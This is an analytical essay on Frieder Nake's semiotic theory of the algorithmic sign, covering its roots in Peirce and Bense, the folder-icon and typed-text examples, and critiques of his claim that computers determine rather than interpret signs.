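# Frieder Nake's theory of the algorithmic sign

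## Where the theory comes from: Peirce, Bense and the question of what computer science studies

The algorithmic sign is a concept in the theory of computing. Frieder Nake, a German mathematician, computer scientist and pioneer of computer art, introduced it to describe the things people deal with on a computer, such as icons, texts, pictures and programs. He holds that each of them is a sign that a person interprets while a machine processes it without understanding it. The theory rests on the philosophy of signs of the American Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914), which Nake first met in the lectures of the philosopher Max Bense. It also draws on his own account, developed in the 1970s, of the computer as a machine for mental labour.

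Nake was born in Stuttgart in 1938 and studied mathematics there. In 1963 he began to program drawings for the Graphomat Z64, a flatbed plotter from the Zuse company that drew in ink on paper. In November 1965 he and Georg Nees showed their pictures at the Galerie Wendelin Niedlich in Stuttgart, one of three small exhibitions that year that first showed computer art to the public. He took a doctorate in probability theory in 1967, worked in Toronto and Vancouver, and became professor of computer science in Bremen in 1972, as Leonardo's *Frieder Nake* records. By then he had declared that he would not exhibit again. He did not see how he could both contribute to computer art and be an activist against capitalism, according to *SIGGRAPH 2025 Distinguished Artist Award*, ACM SIGGRAPH's notice of a prize for his life's work. He resumed publishing on computer art in the mid-1980s.

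### Peirce's sign

For Peirce, a sign has three parts. When a lifeguard hoists a red flag to warn of a dangerous current, the flag, which we would ordinarily call the sign, is only the *representamen*, the part that the senses can perceive. The current is the *object*, what the representamen stands for. The *interpretant* is the meaning, which for a bather who sees the flag is perhaps that she had better stay on the sand today. Nake (2002), in *Data, Information, and Knowledge*, summarizes Peirce's idea by saying that a representamen stands for an object by virtue of an interpretant.

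The sign itself is the relation between the three. Analysing the cloth in a laboratory would not reveal any danger in it, just as examining a woman alone would not reveal that she is an aunt. The cloth stands for danger when it is tied to a plank that sticks out of a lorry, but it stands for nothing when it is left in a cupboard.

Nake (2001) adds a condition in *Das algorithmische Zeichen* ("The Algorithmic Sign"), the paper that sets out his theory. He writes that people make signs rather than come across them in the world, least of all in nature, and that there is no sign without an active human being. Peirce did not always go so far. One of his examples was a bullet hole, which is a sign of a shot whether or not anybody recognises it as one. Requiring a human mind for every sign settles part of the question about machines before any machine is examined, and the requirement in this strict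 form is Nake's.

An interpretant is a further sign that translates the first one, as Nake (1992) explains in *Eine semiotische Betrachtung zu Diagrammen* ("A Semiotic Look at Diagrams"). If the bather is asked what the flag means, she has to answer with another sign, such as a sentence, a gesture or a sketch of the undertow. Her sentence is again a representamen, with its own object and interpretant, and she can be asked what it means in turn. The chain has no natural end because every answer is another sign, so people just stop at some point. Only an infinite God, Nake remarks, could grasp the whole meaning of a sign; everyone else makes do with a partial understanding, which is good enough for most purposes.

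A concept that contains itself in this way is *recursive*. Nake thinks this makes Peirce's sign ideally suited to computing, which he regards as the field of practical recursion. The similarity seems looser than he suggests, because a recursive procedure in a program needs a stopping case to return a result, and Peirce's chain has none.

One more set of terms comes from the American philosopher Charles W. Morris, who distinguished three dimensions in which one can study signs. Nake ties each of them to a question. *Syntactics* asks how a sign signifies and looks only at its material form: the colour of the flag, its shape, its place on the pole. *Semantics* asks what it signifies, which is the conventional meaning that a notice board at the beach entrance might list. *Pragmatics* asks why and what for, and here the particular person comes in, with her purposes: the bather stays out, while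 a surfer may fetch his board. With R for representamen, O for object and I for interpretant, Nake writes the full sign as

((R – O) – I).

The brackets in the formula mean that the interpretant attaches to the pair of flag and current, not to the flag alone. Someone who reads a sign moves from R to I, while someone who makes one, like the lifeguard who starts from the intention to warn, moves from I to R. Without the personal context, only (R – O) remains, which Nake calls information. If the shared cultural meaning is also removed, that leaves (R), which he calls data. Nake considers pragmatics the genuine dimension of semiotics, the study of signs. He finds syntax and semantics useful for detail but thinks they have no semiotic relevance on their own. A linguist who studies grammar or word meaning would hardly accept this ranking.

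### What Nake took from Max Bense

Bense taught philosophy in Stuttgart and wanted to make aesthetics exact. Nake says he was lucky to attend Bense's lectures, which led him to Peirce early. He says he has been neither able nor willing to part from Peirce since.

Bense called the three terms of the triad *Mittel* (the means, Peirce's representamen), *Objektbezug* (the relation to the object) and *Interpretant*, according to Taranto (1982), writing in the Stuttgart school's journal *Semiosis*. Bense's colleague Elisabeth Walther defined the sign in her textbook as a triple of relations, in a passage that Bogarin (1989) quotes. Bogarin adds that one can perceive the means of a sign but never the sign relation, which is close to what Nake later says about shapes on a screen. Taranto reports that Bense also held that whatever exists is what a triadic sign relation represents. Nake makes the more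 modest claim that people can think about the world only in signs, and he leaves open what the world consists of.

Nake also takes from Bense the idea that a work of art is a sign made up of simpler signs, and that its beauty has to do with this. He adopts this view explicitly in his 1992 essay on diagrams and notes that Bense's whole work rests on it. He describes a diagram as being made on two levels. The designer first chooses the elementary shapes, with a good deal of artistic freedom, and then arranges them, with hardly any freedom, so that the relations between them match the relations in the subject. This match makes a flow chart or a bar chart a sign, even if no box or bar looks like what it stands for.

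The same essay contains Nake's clearest departure from Bense's circle. In the early 1960s several researchers in that circle tried to measure beauty. They took the American mathematician George David Birkhoff's definition of aesthetic measure as order divided by complexity and recast it with the statistics of information theory, which gave a number that could be calculated from the object. Nake answers that nothing is beautiful in itself and that beauty arises between a thing and a person who perceives it, not in either alone. He sees this as a barrier in principle to any aesthetics that tries to infer beauty by examining the object. He does not name Bense here, and on the same page he cites him with approval for the idea that a great work of art could have been different in every part. But the essay opens with the Stuttgart measurements, so there is little doubt that the objection is aimed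 at Bense and his circle.

This also repeats the argument about the red flag. If a sign is a relation, inspecting its material side, however exactly, misses most of it. Nake will use this against the idea that a computer processes meanings, since it has only the material side to work on.

### The machine for mental labour

During his years away from art, Nake asked how computers affect work. He titled a 1977 paper *Informationssysteme als Mittel zur Maschinisierung von Kopfarbeit* ("information systems as a means of mechanizing mental labour"), and he kept using the phrase. In Nake's account, the computer is the general means by which people hand mental activities over to machines, as earlier machines took over manual work. Somebody has to construct a software counterpart for each activity. In *Human–computer interaction viewed as pseudo-communication* (2001), Nake and his Bremen colleague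 Susanne Grabowski explain that English has no good word for *Maschinisierung*. They settle for "mechanization", though strictly that is only one historical form of it.

They divide the process into three reductions. Nake's example of the "beautifier", from the essay on diagrams, shows how these reductions work. The beautifier is a program that tidies up drawings, a job otherwise done by a designer with an eye for order.

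1. The *semiotic reduction* puts descriptions in the place of things. The drawing becomes a list of lines and boxes with positions and sizes, and the designer's eye becomes a list of conditions: lines that are almost horizontal shall be horizontal, boxes of almost equal size shall be equal.
2. The *syntactic reduction* strips the description of everything except form. Whether a box stands for a department or a pump no longer plays any part.
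3. The *algorithmic reduction* turns what is left into something computable, here a procedure that finds new positions which meet the conditions.

Nake noticed that each single condition is easy to write down, but that when the drawing is rich and the conditions interlock, the list grows long and the program needs a lot of time. He also noticed that the beautifiers of 1992 got only as far as the right-angled grid, where professional designers start to build their sketches into systems. Software has long since passed that point, so his argument now depends on his more general remark that judging a thing's value is more than calculating.

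The economic account explains why anybody pays for such a program and what becomes of the designer's job, but not how a mental activity can get into a machine. Nake and Grabowski take the everyday phrase "to get something into the computer" literally and find that no thing or process can get in as it is. Somebody must first replace it with a sign, which stands for it and refers to it, so only signs get in. In the 2001 paper, Nake describes a skin of signs that has to grow over reality before software can take hold of it. The theory presumably also covers a temperature sensor, which feeds a computer without anybody describing anything at the time, because an engineer decided beforehand which voltage stands for which temperature. This seems right, though it moves the human act from use to design.

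Nake's second reason for turning to a theory of signs was software itself, which is both a text and a machine. He shows that neither word is enough on its own, since a printed program has no switch and cannot be read aloud like other texts. It works as a machine only because a computer can execute the text. A theory of labour and its costs has no terms for such an object, whereas a theory of signs at least starts from things that people read.

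This led Nake to an answer to the question of what computer science studies. The American computer scientist Peter Denning had raised the question of the discipline's identity in 1991 and, in Nake's view, left it in an unsettling state. Nake proposes that computer science is a *technical semiotics*, related to the study of signs as electrical engineering is to physics. He believes that this idea and the economic account together give the discipline its foundation. He says outright that the theory has no consequences for software engineering in the narrow sense.

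### The texts before 2001

Nake and Grabowski write that their group had worked for thirty years from the assumption that the study of computing should rest on the concept of the sign. Nake's own list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen*, suggests a less steady focus on the sign. By his account, the 1974 book *Ästhetik als Informationsverarbeitung* ("Aesthetics as Information Processing") was the first to have the sign as its guiding thread. Judging by their titles, his publications over almost the next two decades dealt with labour, office systems, software ergonomics and some art, and neither "sign" nor "semiotic" appears in a title until the diagram essay of 1992. Even his criticism of artificial intelligence began in terms of labour rather than signs. In *Human-Machine Interface*, Nake (1984) takes up the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum's promise of knowledge machines and asks how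 Feigenbaum pictures the relation between knowledge, wealth and labour.

Nake speaks of a long slumber that ended around 1990, when German computer scientists began to debate the theory of their subject. In 1994 he published *Human-computer interaction: signs and signals interfacing*, which argued against seeing person and computer as more or less equal partners. That view rested on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that both are information-processing systems. Nake argued instead that what is a full sign for the person becomes a mere signal, with nothing left to interpret, once it enters the machine. A 1997 essay in an issue of *Semiosis* honouring Elisabeth Walther-Bense extended the argument from interaction to the objects of computing in general.

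Nake does not claim to have been the first to have the basic idea. The people he credits include Heinz Zemanek, who wrote on semiotics and programming languages in 1966; Saul Gorn, who looked for the basic semiotic concepts of the new discipline in 1968; Mihai Nadin, who saw earliest and most clearly that software is both an engineering product and an arrangement of signs; and the Danish linguist Peter Bøgh Andersen, whose 1990 dissertation tried to work out what is distinctive about signs on a computer. Andersen started from the sign theory of his countryman Louis Hjelmslev and later moved towards Peirce's. In 2000 he brought Nake to Aarhus as a guest, and the two began a book that Nake still listed as forthcoming in 2008. Their conversations there led to an idea absent from the earlier texts, that a single sign has two interpretants, one for the person and one for the machine.

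## The folder icon: one sign read in two ways

The main example in Nake's 2001 paper is the drawing of a folder that an operating system shows on the screen. Physically, it is light of a certain colour and shape at a certain place. The user can move, recolour or enlarge it, and only the shape stays the same. Like the red flag in the cupboard, the light is not yet a sign. It becomes part of one when somebody learns the operating system and starts to take the light for a directory, a piece of software that lists the names of files that belong together.

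The patch of light is the representamen and the directory is the object. The interpretant depends on the user. In Nake's example, it is the user's thought that she has put everything she needs for her essay in the folder. A colleague who borrows the computer sees the same shape and could open the same directory, but to him the icon may mean only that the folder is hers and he should leave it alone.

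Nake adds that people more often start from the interpretant, as the lifeguard did. The user first wants to organise her work in a certain way, then creates a folder that suits the plan. He also warns against sorting the world into representamens, objects and interpretants, because a thing can change its role. For example, the directory is the object of the icon, but it is also a list of names, each of which stands for a file.

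### Adding the computer

Nake does not spell out what happens in the machine when the user double-clicks on the folder, but roughly, the operating system compares the pointer's position with the areas that the icons occupy and finds the folder's area. It then looks up the directory that belongs to this icon, reads the list of names and draws a window that shows them. The essay plays no part in these steps, which would run in the same way if the folder held holiday photographs or if the double-click were an accident.

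Nake argues that the computer also reads the sign, because the user tells the software through signs what is to happen, so at the surface there is a sign process between the two. In Peirce's theory a sign process has an interpretant, so there must be one on each side. Nake admits that he accepts the computer as an interpreting party somewhat against his own prejudices, and he rejects any association with the view that people and technical systems are equal. He assigns the computer an interpretant because the form of the theory has a place for one, rather than because he discovered it by examining computers.

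The definition of the algorithmic sign then takes three steps.

1. A person and a computer both work on one sign at the same time.
2. For a first version of the concept, Nake holds the representamen and the object fixed. Both parties deal with the same folder shape and the same directory.
3. The interpretant splits in two. The person's side is the *intentional interpretant*, the meaning she gives the sign out of her situation and interests. The computer's side is the *causal interpretant*, the operation that the sign triggers.

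| Element | In the folder example |
|---|---|
| Representamen | The folder-shaped patch of light |
| Object | The directory with its list of file names |
| Intentional interpretant | "Everything I need for this essay" |
| Causal interpretant | Looking up the directory, reading the list, drawing the window |

The distinction between "intentional" and "causal" interpretants came out of Nake's conversations with Andersen in Aarhus, and Nake and Grabowski credit the terms jointly to Nake and Andersen. According to Nake, Andersen had written much more of their joint manuscript by 2001 than he had. The table of contents released by the publisher, Synchron, for the planned book lists a chapter on the algorithmic sign and a later section called "The designer's interpretant". The 2001 definition has no separate place for the designer, although the folder's causal interpretant depends on a programmer's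 decision that a double-click should open things.

The terms also changed slightly. In *Zwei Weisen, das Computerbild zu betrachten* ("Two Ways of Looking at the Computer Image", 2005), Nake and Grabowski called the machine's share the "automatic interpretant", or "determinant" for short.

Nake believes the distinction lets us describe everything that goes on between people and computers in the same terms. Developing software means designing signs with their future double interpretation in mind, and using it means living with the split, which he says can be irritating. For example, the user might copy her folder to a memory stick, go to the library and find that one item was only a shortcut to a file on her desk computer. The computer copied exactly what was in the directory, but she had meant to copy everything she needed for the essay.

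### Determination

Nake uses the term *determination* for what the computer does with a sign. A person interpreting a sign chooses one of several possible meanings. In March the essay folder means work to be done, and in June, when the essay is finished, it means an archive or something to delete, even though its files haven't changed. The computer only fixes the one meaning that a general scheme set beforehand. Nake calls determination the limiting case of interpretation, in which only one meaning is possible.

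Nake also explains the difference between interpretation and determination through context. People interpret by producing a context and selecting from it, as the user does when she looks at her folder with a deadline in mind. The computer determines within a single context, computability, which is fixed in advance. It precisely and repeatably executes a computable function, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a finite, unambiguous procedure can carry out. Here the inputs are the click and the current contents of the disk, and the output is the window. The same inputs give the same window every time, and as Nake remarks, we would be dissatisfied if they didn't.

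As with the beautifier, people have to set up this context first. They had to turn the desk and its paper folders into lists and coordinates before a click could do anything to them. Nake and Grabowski's 2005 essay makes a related point about how people and processors come to read a program. People have to learn and practise, whereas a processor only has to be built. The processor has no leeway, because its way of determining the next step is part of its construction.

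Nake briefly addresses an apparent counterexample. Programmers speak of *overloading* when one symbol has several meanings. In many programming languages, a plus sign adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text. Desktop systems do something similar with folders. Dragging a file onto a folder commonly moves the file if the folder is on the same disk, but copies it if the folder is on another disk. Context seems to determine which result the gesture has.

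Nake grants that one representamen can relate to different objects here, but only in a limited way that somebody has fixed in advance. The system checks only which disk the folder is on, because a programmer wrote that check. A user might also drag her essay folder to the top left corner of the screen to remind herself that it is urgent. This makes the position a sign, with a meaning nobody had defined in advance. The computer stores the new coordinates, but none of its operations has anything to do with urgency. The example supports Nake, although it also shows that not everything a person reads in an icon has a causal counterpart in the computer.

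### The signal

Inside the machine, only a *signal* remains of the sign. Nake still considers this signal a special kind of sign, one in which interpretant and object coincide. For the user, the directory is distinct from what it means to her, and she could argue with a colleague about that meaning. Inside the machine, the click stands for an operation, which is also its only meaning.

This does not fit the definition as it stands. If the object stays fixed, it is the directory for both parties. If object and interpretant coincide in the signal, the causal interpretant must then also be the directory. But a directory is a list of names, and Nake describes the causal interpretant as the execution of a function. Nake and Grabowski avoid this problem in their English article of the same year by letting the object change. They write that the reduction produces a new sign, which usually keeps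 the old representamen in a physically transformed version but now signifies an operation on the machine. This operation tends to coincide with its interpretant. The fixed object is therefore best taken as a simplification. Nake's wording allows for this, since he fixes the object only for a first step and leaves room for further splits in the object or the representamen.

The other difficulty is that Nake calls the signal inside the machine one-place, though by his own account it should have two places. He calls the sign outside the machine three-place because it relates a representamen, an object and an interpretant. When the object and the interpretant coincide, two terms remain, the representamen and whatever the other two have merged into. Nake also writes that in a signal the relation of meaning is absorbed into the relation of designation, which he called a two-place relation earlier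 in the same paper.

Nake and Grabowski are also inconsistent about what the reduction leaves of the sign. In one passage they say it leaves only the physical substance, but in another they say this substance keeps a bit of its relational character because it causes certain events during the computation. *The Semiotic Machine* (Engle 2008) quotes the semiotician Winfried Nöth as calling the signs in a computer "quasi-signs", which result from reducing a three-part process to a two-part one in which an object still affects the sign.

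"One-place" may be a fair description of what crosses the interface, which is only a coded pulse. Inside the machine, though, the pulse has its effect only because it is connected with a particular directory, and that connection is a relation, even if a purely causal one. If signals had only one place, nothing in a computer would refer to anything, but a two-place signal at least links a pattern to the directory it picks out. Someone who wanted to defend the idea of meaning in machines could start from that link. Nake does not need to claim that signals have only one place. He can grant the link and answer that a link without a separate interpretant is still not meaning.

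### Limiting case, trivial interpretation, zero

Over two decades Nake described the machine's share in different words. In 2001 he called it the limiting case of interpretation. That year he and Grabowski also saw no good reason to assume that computers could ever interpret signs "except for the most trivial kind of interpretation". They regretted that computer scientists use the word "interpreter" for a program that reads another program and makes the computer carry out its instructions.

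Nake's wording is most generous to the computer in the middle of the period. Engle quotes from a 2005 text by Nake and from the manuscript with Andersen: "Ontologically the computer is not interpreting. Logically it is." The machine does not really interpret, but it has the interpreter's place in the scheme, and Nake and Andersen therefore defined the algorithmic sign as one that is interpreted twice. Engle heads his article with a sentence in which Nake states that humans are no longer the only ones capable of interpreting signs.

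Nake wrote *Remix Aesthetics and Semiotic Animals* with the American media artist Mark Amerika. The text is undated but cites a book from 2011, and an editor's note attributes this version to Nake. Nake and Amerika say flatly that computers cannot interpret, then define signals as "signs in trivial interpretation" and add that an activity with only one possible result is better called determination. They reconcile these statements by distinguishing two senses of "semiotic". No machine can be semiotic in the strong sense, which requires interpretation, but in a weak sense computers do deal with signs, on a low and trivial level.

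By 2022 Nake has dropped the qualification. In *An Interview with Frieder Nake* (Amerika, 2022), he says the computer "has no capability of interpreting. Just zero." It works only on the syntactics of signs, their form, and not on what they refer to or what anyone wants with them. He still likes the expression "semiotic machine", though he now calls the closely related "semiotic engine" nice but false.

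Nake probably did not change his mind about computers. In every version, the machine fixes a single result under rules that somebody gave it, with no leeway. The 2001 paper already says that a computer, like any other machine, cannot interpret at all in the full sense of the word. The blunter tone of the interview cannot be a reaction to ChatGPT, which came out some months later. Earlier in the interview, Nake says that he feels personally insulted whenever somebody connects the brain with the computer, which may explain the tone better than any new argument.

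Still, the choice of words matters for the theory. A limiting case belongs to the series it limits, as a circle is still an ellipse. If determination is interpretation with the range narrowed to one, then person and machine differ by degree, and one can ask how much leeway a system would need before it counted as interpreting a little. Describing the machine's interpretation as "zero" rules out that question. It also weakens the definition, because if the computer does not interpret in any sense, then the causal interpretant is not an interpretant, and the folder is an ordinary sign with a mechanism attached. The algorithmic sign is a new kind of sign only if the machine's share counts as interpretation at least formally. The 2005 wording, in which the computer interprets logically but not ontologically, seems the most careful because it keeps the concept without attributing any understanding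 to the machine.

### Is the argument circular?

Nake wrote in 2001 that the computer cannot interpret if "interpretation" means ascribing a meaning that is relevant to action and belongs to the situation, context and interest of a living bodily being. A computer is not a living bodily being, so the conclusion follows, but only because the definition excludes computers regardless of how they behave. Even a machine that handled the essay folder as sensibly as the best human assistant, noticed the missing file and asked about it before the trip to the library would not be interpreting by this definition.

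The definition is also hard to reconcile with Nake's requirement that every sign involve an active human being. A dog that jumps up when its owner takes the lead off the hook is a living bodily being with an interest in the matter, so it meets the condition for interpretation, but it is not the human being that a sign requires. Nake does not say which condition he would give up. Presumably the reference to life and body matters more to him, because he and Grabowski give a reason for it. People are naturally evolved creatures with bodies, minds and an innate interest in staying alive, while computers are machines that people made.

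That could become a full argument. A meaning that is relevant to action requires somebody to whom the outcome matters, and one can doubt that anything matters to a device with nothing to lose. One would still have to show that only living things can have something at stake. Nake and Grabowski do not try to show this. They call the difference simple, insurmountable and trivial, and say that their article is not the place for the debate.

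The appeal to determination avoids this circularity because it starts from how computers work. A computer executes computable functions, these allow only one result, and where only one result is possible, nobody interprets. The last step is weak. Nake and Grabowski support it by claiming that the experience of freedom is the essence of interpretation. But a person who sees the essay folder and thinks of her essay seldom experiences a choice, and she would still be interpreting the icon if her brain also followed strict laws. So they would need to show that human interpretation is free in a sense that matters, which is at least as hard as the question about machines.

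Ekdahl (2008), in *Semiotics, Models and Computing*, reaches the same denial without mentioning living bodies. He argues that a linguistic system consists of a description and an interpretation of that description. If a computer were a semiotic system, it would have to be able to describe its own interpretation, which he holds is impossible. Ekdahl at least names an ability that one could look for, but people may not have it either, since Peirce's chain of interpretants has no end at which a description would be complete.

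In the 2001 paper, Nake writes that Peirce's semiotics is a formal theory that supplies means of description but no explanations. He says this makes it safe to apply to computers, since one can enter an interpretant on the machine's side without claiming that the machine understands anything. But if the theory only describes, it also cannot show that the machine does not understand. For the folder, it accurately records that one click has a fixed result in the computer and an open range of meanings for the user. Somebody who thought that the computer had a dim understanding of folders could fill in the same four rows of the table. To rule out such understanding, Nake has to rely on his beliefs about life, bodies and freedom, which do not come from Peirce's theory of signs.

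## The typed text: why a machine that calculates seems to understand

A computer that handles text can seem to understand it, in a way that a folder icon does not, because language is the main evidence people have of one another's thoughts. In their paper on pseudo-communication, Nake and Grabowski argue that meaning is what a writer has in mind and tries to put into words, and that she does not type it into the file. The computer receives only a series of coded signals, for example in ASCII, a standard table that gives each character a number.

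They give no sample word, so this one is only an illustration. A woman in Bremen writes to a friend in German about where to meet and types *Bank*, which can mean a bench or a bank. The computer receives the codes 66, 97, 110 and 107 in either case, and the friend could not tell from these numbers which one she means.

### From the bench to four numbers

The three reductions that turned a designer's eye into the beautifier also apply to a letter. The writer carries out the semiotic reduction herself when she replaces the bench with a word, as people did long before computers. The syntactic reduction drops the bench and everything she associates with the word, such as the view or last summer, and leaves a row of letters. Engineers prepared the algorithmic reduction in advance by agreeing on a table of codes and writing procedures for it. To put the word in capitals, for instance, a program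 can subtract 32 from the code of each lowercase letter, which turns 97, 110 and 107 into 65, 78 and 75, the codes for A, N and K. The subtraction is the same whether the writer wants capitals because she is excited or because the word is a heading.

Nake and Grabowski add that "transformation" would be the more general term, since the process looks like a reduction only from some points of view. They also think the computer could do nothing useful without this process. They therefore ask how people can rely on "the nonsense computer" when they are trying to make sense of something. Their account of software development gives part of the answer. Programmers look for computable steps that lead from the input to an output that users will find correct and meaningful, so it is the programmers who fit form to meaning.

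A computer can usually tell from context which meaning of *Bank* is intended. The German plurals differ (*Bänke* for benches, *Banken* for banks), and a letter about a bench is likely to mention a park or a river, while one about a bank mentions an account. A translation program can usually choose the right English word from such clues, all of which are matters of form. The four character codes of *Bank* do not carry the distinction, but the thousands of codes in a longer text usually do. Nake can accept this, because the program is still only calculating on shapes. But then his claim cannot rest on missing information. He has to hold that even a machine that never confused benches with banks would not mean either one by the word.

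### Two processes and no exchange

Nake and Grabowski describe a person's dealings with a computer as two independent processes, whereas people usually picture a conversation in which something goes back and forth. The person takes part in a sign process, which her culture and her dealings with other people influence and which stays open to new interpretations. The computer runs a signal process whose steps the program prescribes. Each party belongs to the other's environment and adapts to it, and the keyboard and screen couple the two.

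Suppose the writer looks up a synonym for *Bank* in her word processor, and it lists *Geldinstitut*, a financial institution. The program has only retrieved an entry from a list, but on reading it she realizes that her friend might misread the letter, so she changes the word to *Parkbank*, a park bench.

Nake and Grabowski conclude that person and computer don't really exchange anything, although they first describe an exchange of signs in which the sign becomes a signal and then a sign again. The sign belongs entirely to the person and the signal entirely to the computer, so they call the process *pseudo-communication*. Typing comes closest to an exchange because each key has a fixed code, whereas the output is open to any reading. In their view, people who speak of communication correctly describe how the behaviour looks, but not what goes on underneath.

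This argument would also rule out communication by letter, because it requires meaning to pass from one party to the other. If the woman posts her letter on paper, only the ink reaches her friend, and he has to make sense of it himself. The difference must be that the friend interprets what he receives and the computer, according to Nake, does not. We have to know already that the computer doesn't interpret before we can call the process pseudo-communication, so the missing exchange of meaning is not separate evidence against the computer.

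The two processes may also be less separate than the theory requires. Nöth (2008), in *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, cites a passage in which Peirce imagines a psychologist who cuts out a lobe of Peirce's brain and, when Peirce can no longer express himself, declares that his faculty of language was in that lobe. Peirce replies that if the psychologist had stolen his inkstand, his thoughts would not have come to him either, so the faculty is "equally localized in my inkstand". The writer in Bremen likewise found out what she wanted to say partly by using the list of synonyms. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the meaning is in her mind and the machine has only the codes, although it does not make the word processor a thinker, any more than Peirce's inkstand was one.

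### Why people credit computers with thought

Nake and Grabowski want to explain how intelligent people came to believe that a machine could have the ability they prize most in themselves. They argue that data and programs originate as signs. Brains and computers both work on signs, and computers do so with great success, so it seems fair to assume that the two are in some way equal. The change from sign to signal and back is instant and hidden, so someone watching the screen sees only words. She cannot help reading them as words and fitting them into her own purposes as soon as they appear. She then credits the machine with the sense she has made of them.

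Interactive use presumably strengthens the impression that the machine understands, though Nake thinks it changes little. He told Amerika in 2022 that the only difference is that people who supply data during the run, instead of beforehand, can take into account what has happened so far.

The explanation is plausible, but handling signs isn't enough to make a machine seem to understand them. A photocopier handles signs, and nobody thinks it understands them. The output also has to suit the situation, so the explanation depends mostly on the remark that computers work on signs *successfully*. Explaining how a belief arises also doesn't refute it. Someone who gets letters from a stranger sees only words and supplies the meaning herself, and she is right to assume that the writer has a mind.

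The American computer scientists Newell and Simon also defended the belief with a worked-out theory in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a *physical symbol system* as a set of physical patterns, called symbols, that combine into larger expressions, together with processes that create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. They hypothesise that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to behave intelligently.

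Nake and Grabowski call the hypothesis notorious and read it as claiming that people and computers are merely two cases of information-processing systems. This is not quite fair, because Newell and Simon do not say that every computer thinks. They say a system must also have the right size and organisation. They compare their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors learn what kind of cause to look for, even though many diseases have other causes. They also say that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence about the world can show whether it is.

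Part of the disagreement is over the word *interpret*. For Newell and Simon, a system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. Nake calls this determination. In Newell and Simon's terms, an expression *designates* an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. In the savings bank's software, a customer's number designates her account in this sense, because the program can use it to find the balance and change it. Nake would accept all of this, but he denies that any amount of such processing adds up to what a person does when she reads a letter. Newell and Simon measure intelligence by behaviour that suits "the ends of the system", and Nake would presumably ask whether a computer has any ends apart from those of its makers and users.

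Engineers can use the distinction without settling the quarrel. *Machine Semiotics* (beim Graben, Huber-Liebl and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining an utterance's meaning for a speech assistant by the range of actions the assistant can take. On this approach, a heating system that responds to "I'm cold" has to link the words to the radiator but doesn't have to understand what English speakers mean by them. Nake would recognise his causal interpretant in this, though he would hardly call it meaning.

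### The semiotic animal and the semiotic machine

The mathematician Felix Hausdorff called the human being the *semiotic animal*, the animal that lives by signs. In 1963, Thomas Sebeok challenged the belief that humans are the only semiotic animals, as *Biosemiotics and Peirce* recounts. Nake credits Mihai Nadin with the counterpart term for the computer, *semiotic machine*. Nadin notes in *Semiotic Machine* (2007) that people use the term for anything from devices that perform particular operations on signs to a new understanding of living things.

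In the interview with Amerika, Nake defends the term "semiotic machine" by arguing that data and programs hardly exist as matter, but mainly as things that stand for other things. His preference for it over "semiotic engine" seems to matter little. He calls "semiotic engine" false because a computer handles only the form of signs, but that objection applies equally to "semiotic machine".

In the interview, Nake also says he finds it marvellous that people have a machine for sign processes, even such reduced ones, but dangerous because the way it handles signs constantly tempts people to speculate. He says we tend to develop fantasies with no rational foundation around the semiotic machine.

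In *›Informatik‹*, a 2022 German critique of computer science, Brödner blames the discipline's vocabulary for such fantasies. He starts from the same three-part sign and draws on Nake and Grabowski. He thinks the double nature of software as text and machine already encourages the illusion of thought, and that the usual metaphors strengthen it. "Information processing" confuses signals with what people make of them. "Machine learning" is the fitting of a function's parameters to data, whereas learning, for Brödner, means gaining insight. An "autonomous" system would have to set its own rules, but computers follow rules that others set. He compares a program that beats the best Go player to a hydraulic excavator, which outdoes human muscles at certain movements.

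Brödner is right that such words suggest more than anyone has shown. But his own definition of learning is narrow because it requires insight, and a child can learn to swim without gaining any. "Function approximation" accurately describes how a system came about but leaves open what it can do, much as "electrochemistry" does for a brain. Brödner also thought that programs built for one task could hardly be transferred to others. That is no longer true, since a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

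### Bodies, purposes and windows on the world

Nake and Grabowski write that people pick up signals from their environment, turn them into signs and act on their interpretation. When the friend reads *Bank*, light falls on his retina and nerve cells fire, and none of this is labelled "bench" either. On their account, then, a person does not receive meaning from outside any more than a computer does. He makes it himself, "consciously or not", so awareness cannot be what distinguishes him from a computer. This leaves open why no machine can do the same.

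Their answer is again the living body and its interest in staying alive, for which they cite the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. This might help, because words could get their meaning from a body's needs. A bench matters to somebody whose legs get tired, and a bank to somebody who has to buy food. A computer that loses a letter has lost nothing it needed. Nake's later remark to Amerika that the brain is "only life" and the machine has none explains less, because grass is also alive and cannot read letters.

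If meaning depends on having such an interest, however, engineers could try to build one into a machine. A robot might have to find electricity, avoid damage and remember which places were good for it. Its internal signal for a bench would then be tied to how the robot itself fares. Nake could object that designers gave the robot this interest, but people didn't choose their inborn interests either; those came from natural selection. The remaining difference is that the robot was made and people evolved, and Nake and Grabowski give no reason why origin should decide whether a signal has meaning. As it stands, then, the argument from bodies rules out the computer on the desk but not every possible machine, though this doesn't prove that the robot would mean anything by its signals.

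Writers on robots are mostly cautious. *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (2002) asks whether a humanoid robot could find its own signs meaningful if it learned from its surroundings as an infant does, and concludes that such robots are still models of minds. *A biosemiotic note on organisms, animals, machines, cyborgs* calls robots only quasi-autonomous because they depend on human beings and their society. This dependence hardly settles the question, though, since a child also learns language from other people.

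Not all of Peirce's followers draw Nake's conclusion. In *Máquinas semióticas* ("Semiotic Machines"), Nöth (2001) cites Nake for the view that computers process only signals, and agrees as far as ordinary programs go. He uses Peirce's example of a thermometer. A person who reads it forms an idea of the temperature, and this idea is an interpretant. If somebody connects the thermometer to the heating, one event merely triggers another, which Peirce calls automatic regulation. Nöth puts a word processor's list of synonyms in the same class, because it connects strings of letters only with each other and not with the objects they name, such as a bench.

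According to Nöth, the program lacks experience of the world. In the 2008 article he explains this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, so well that readers outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Nöth accepts that the man does not understand the characters because, as Peirce held, understanding a sign takes some earlier acquaintance with what it stands for, and the man has had no experience that he could connect with these shapes. But cameras and arms might help to supply a machine with such experience, so its absence is no ground for excluding machines as such.

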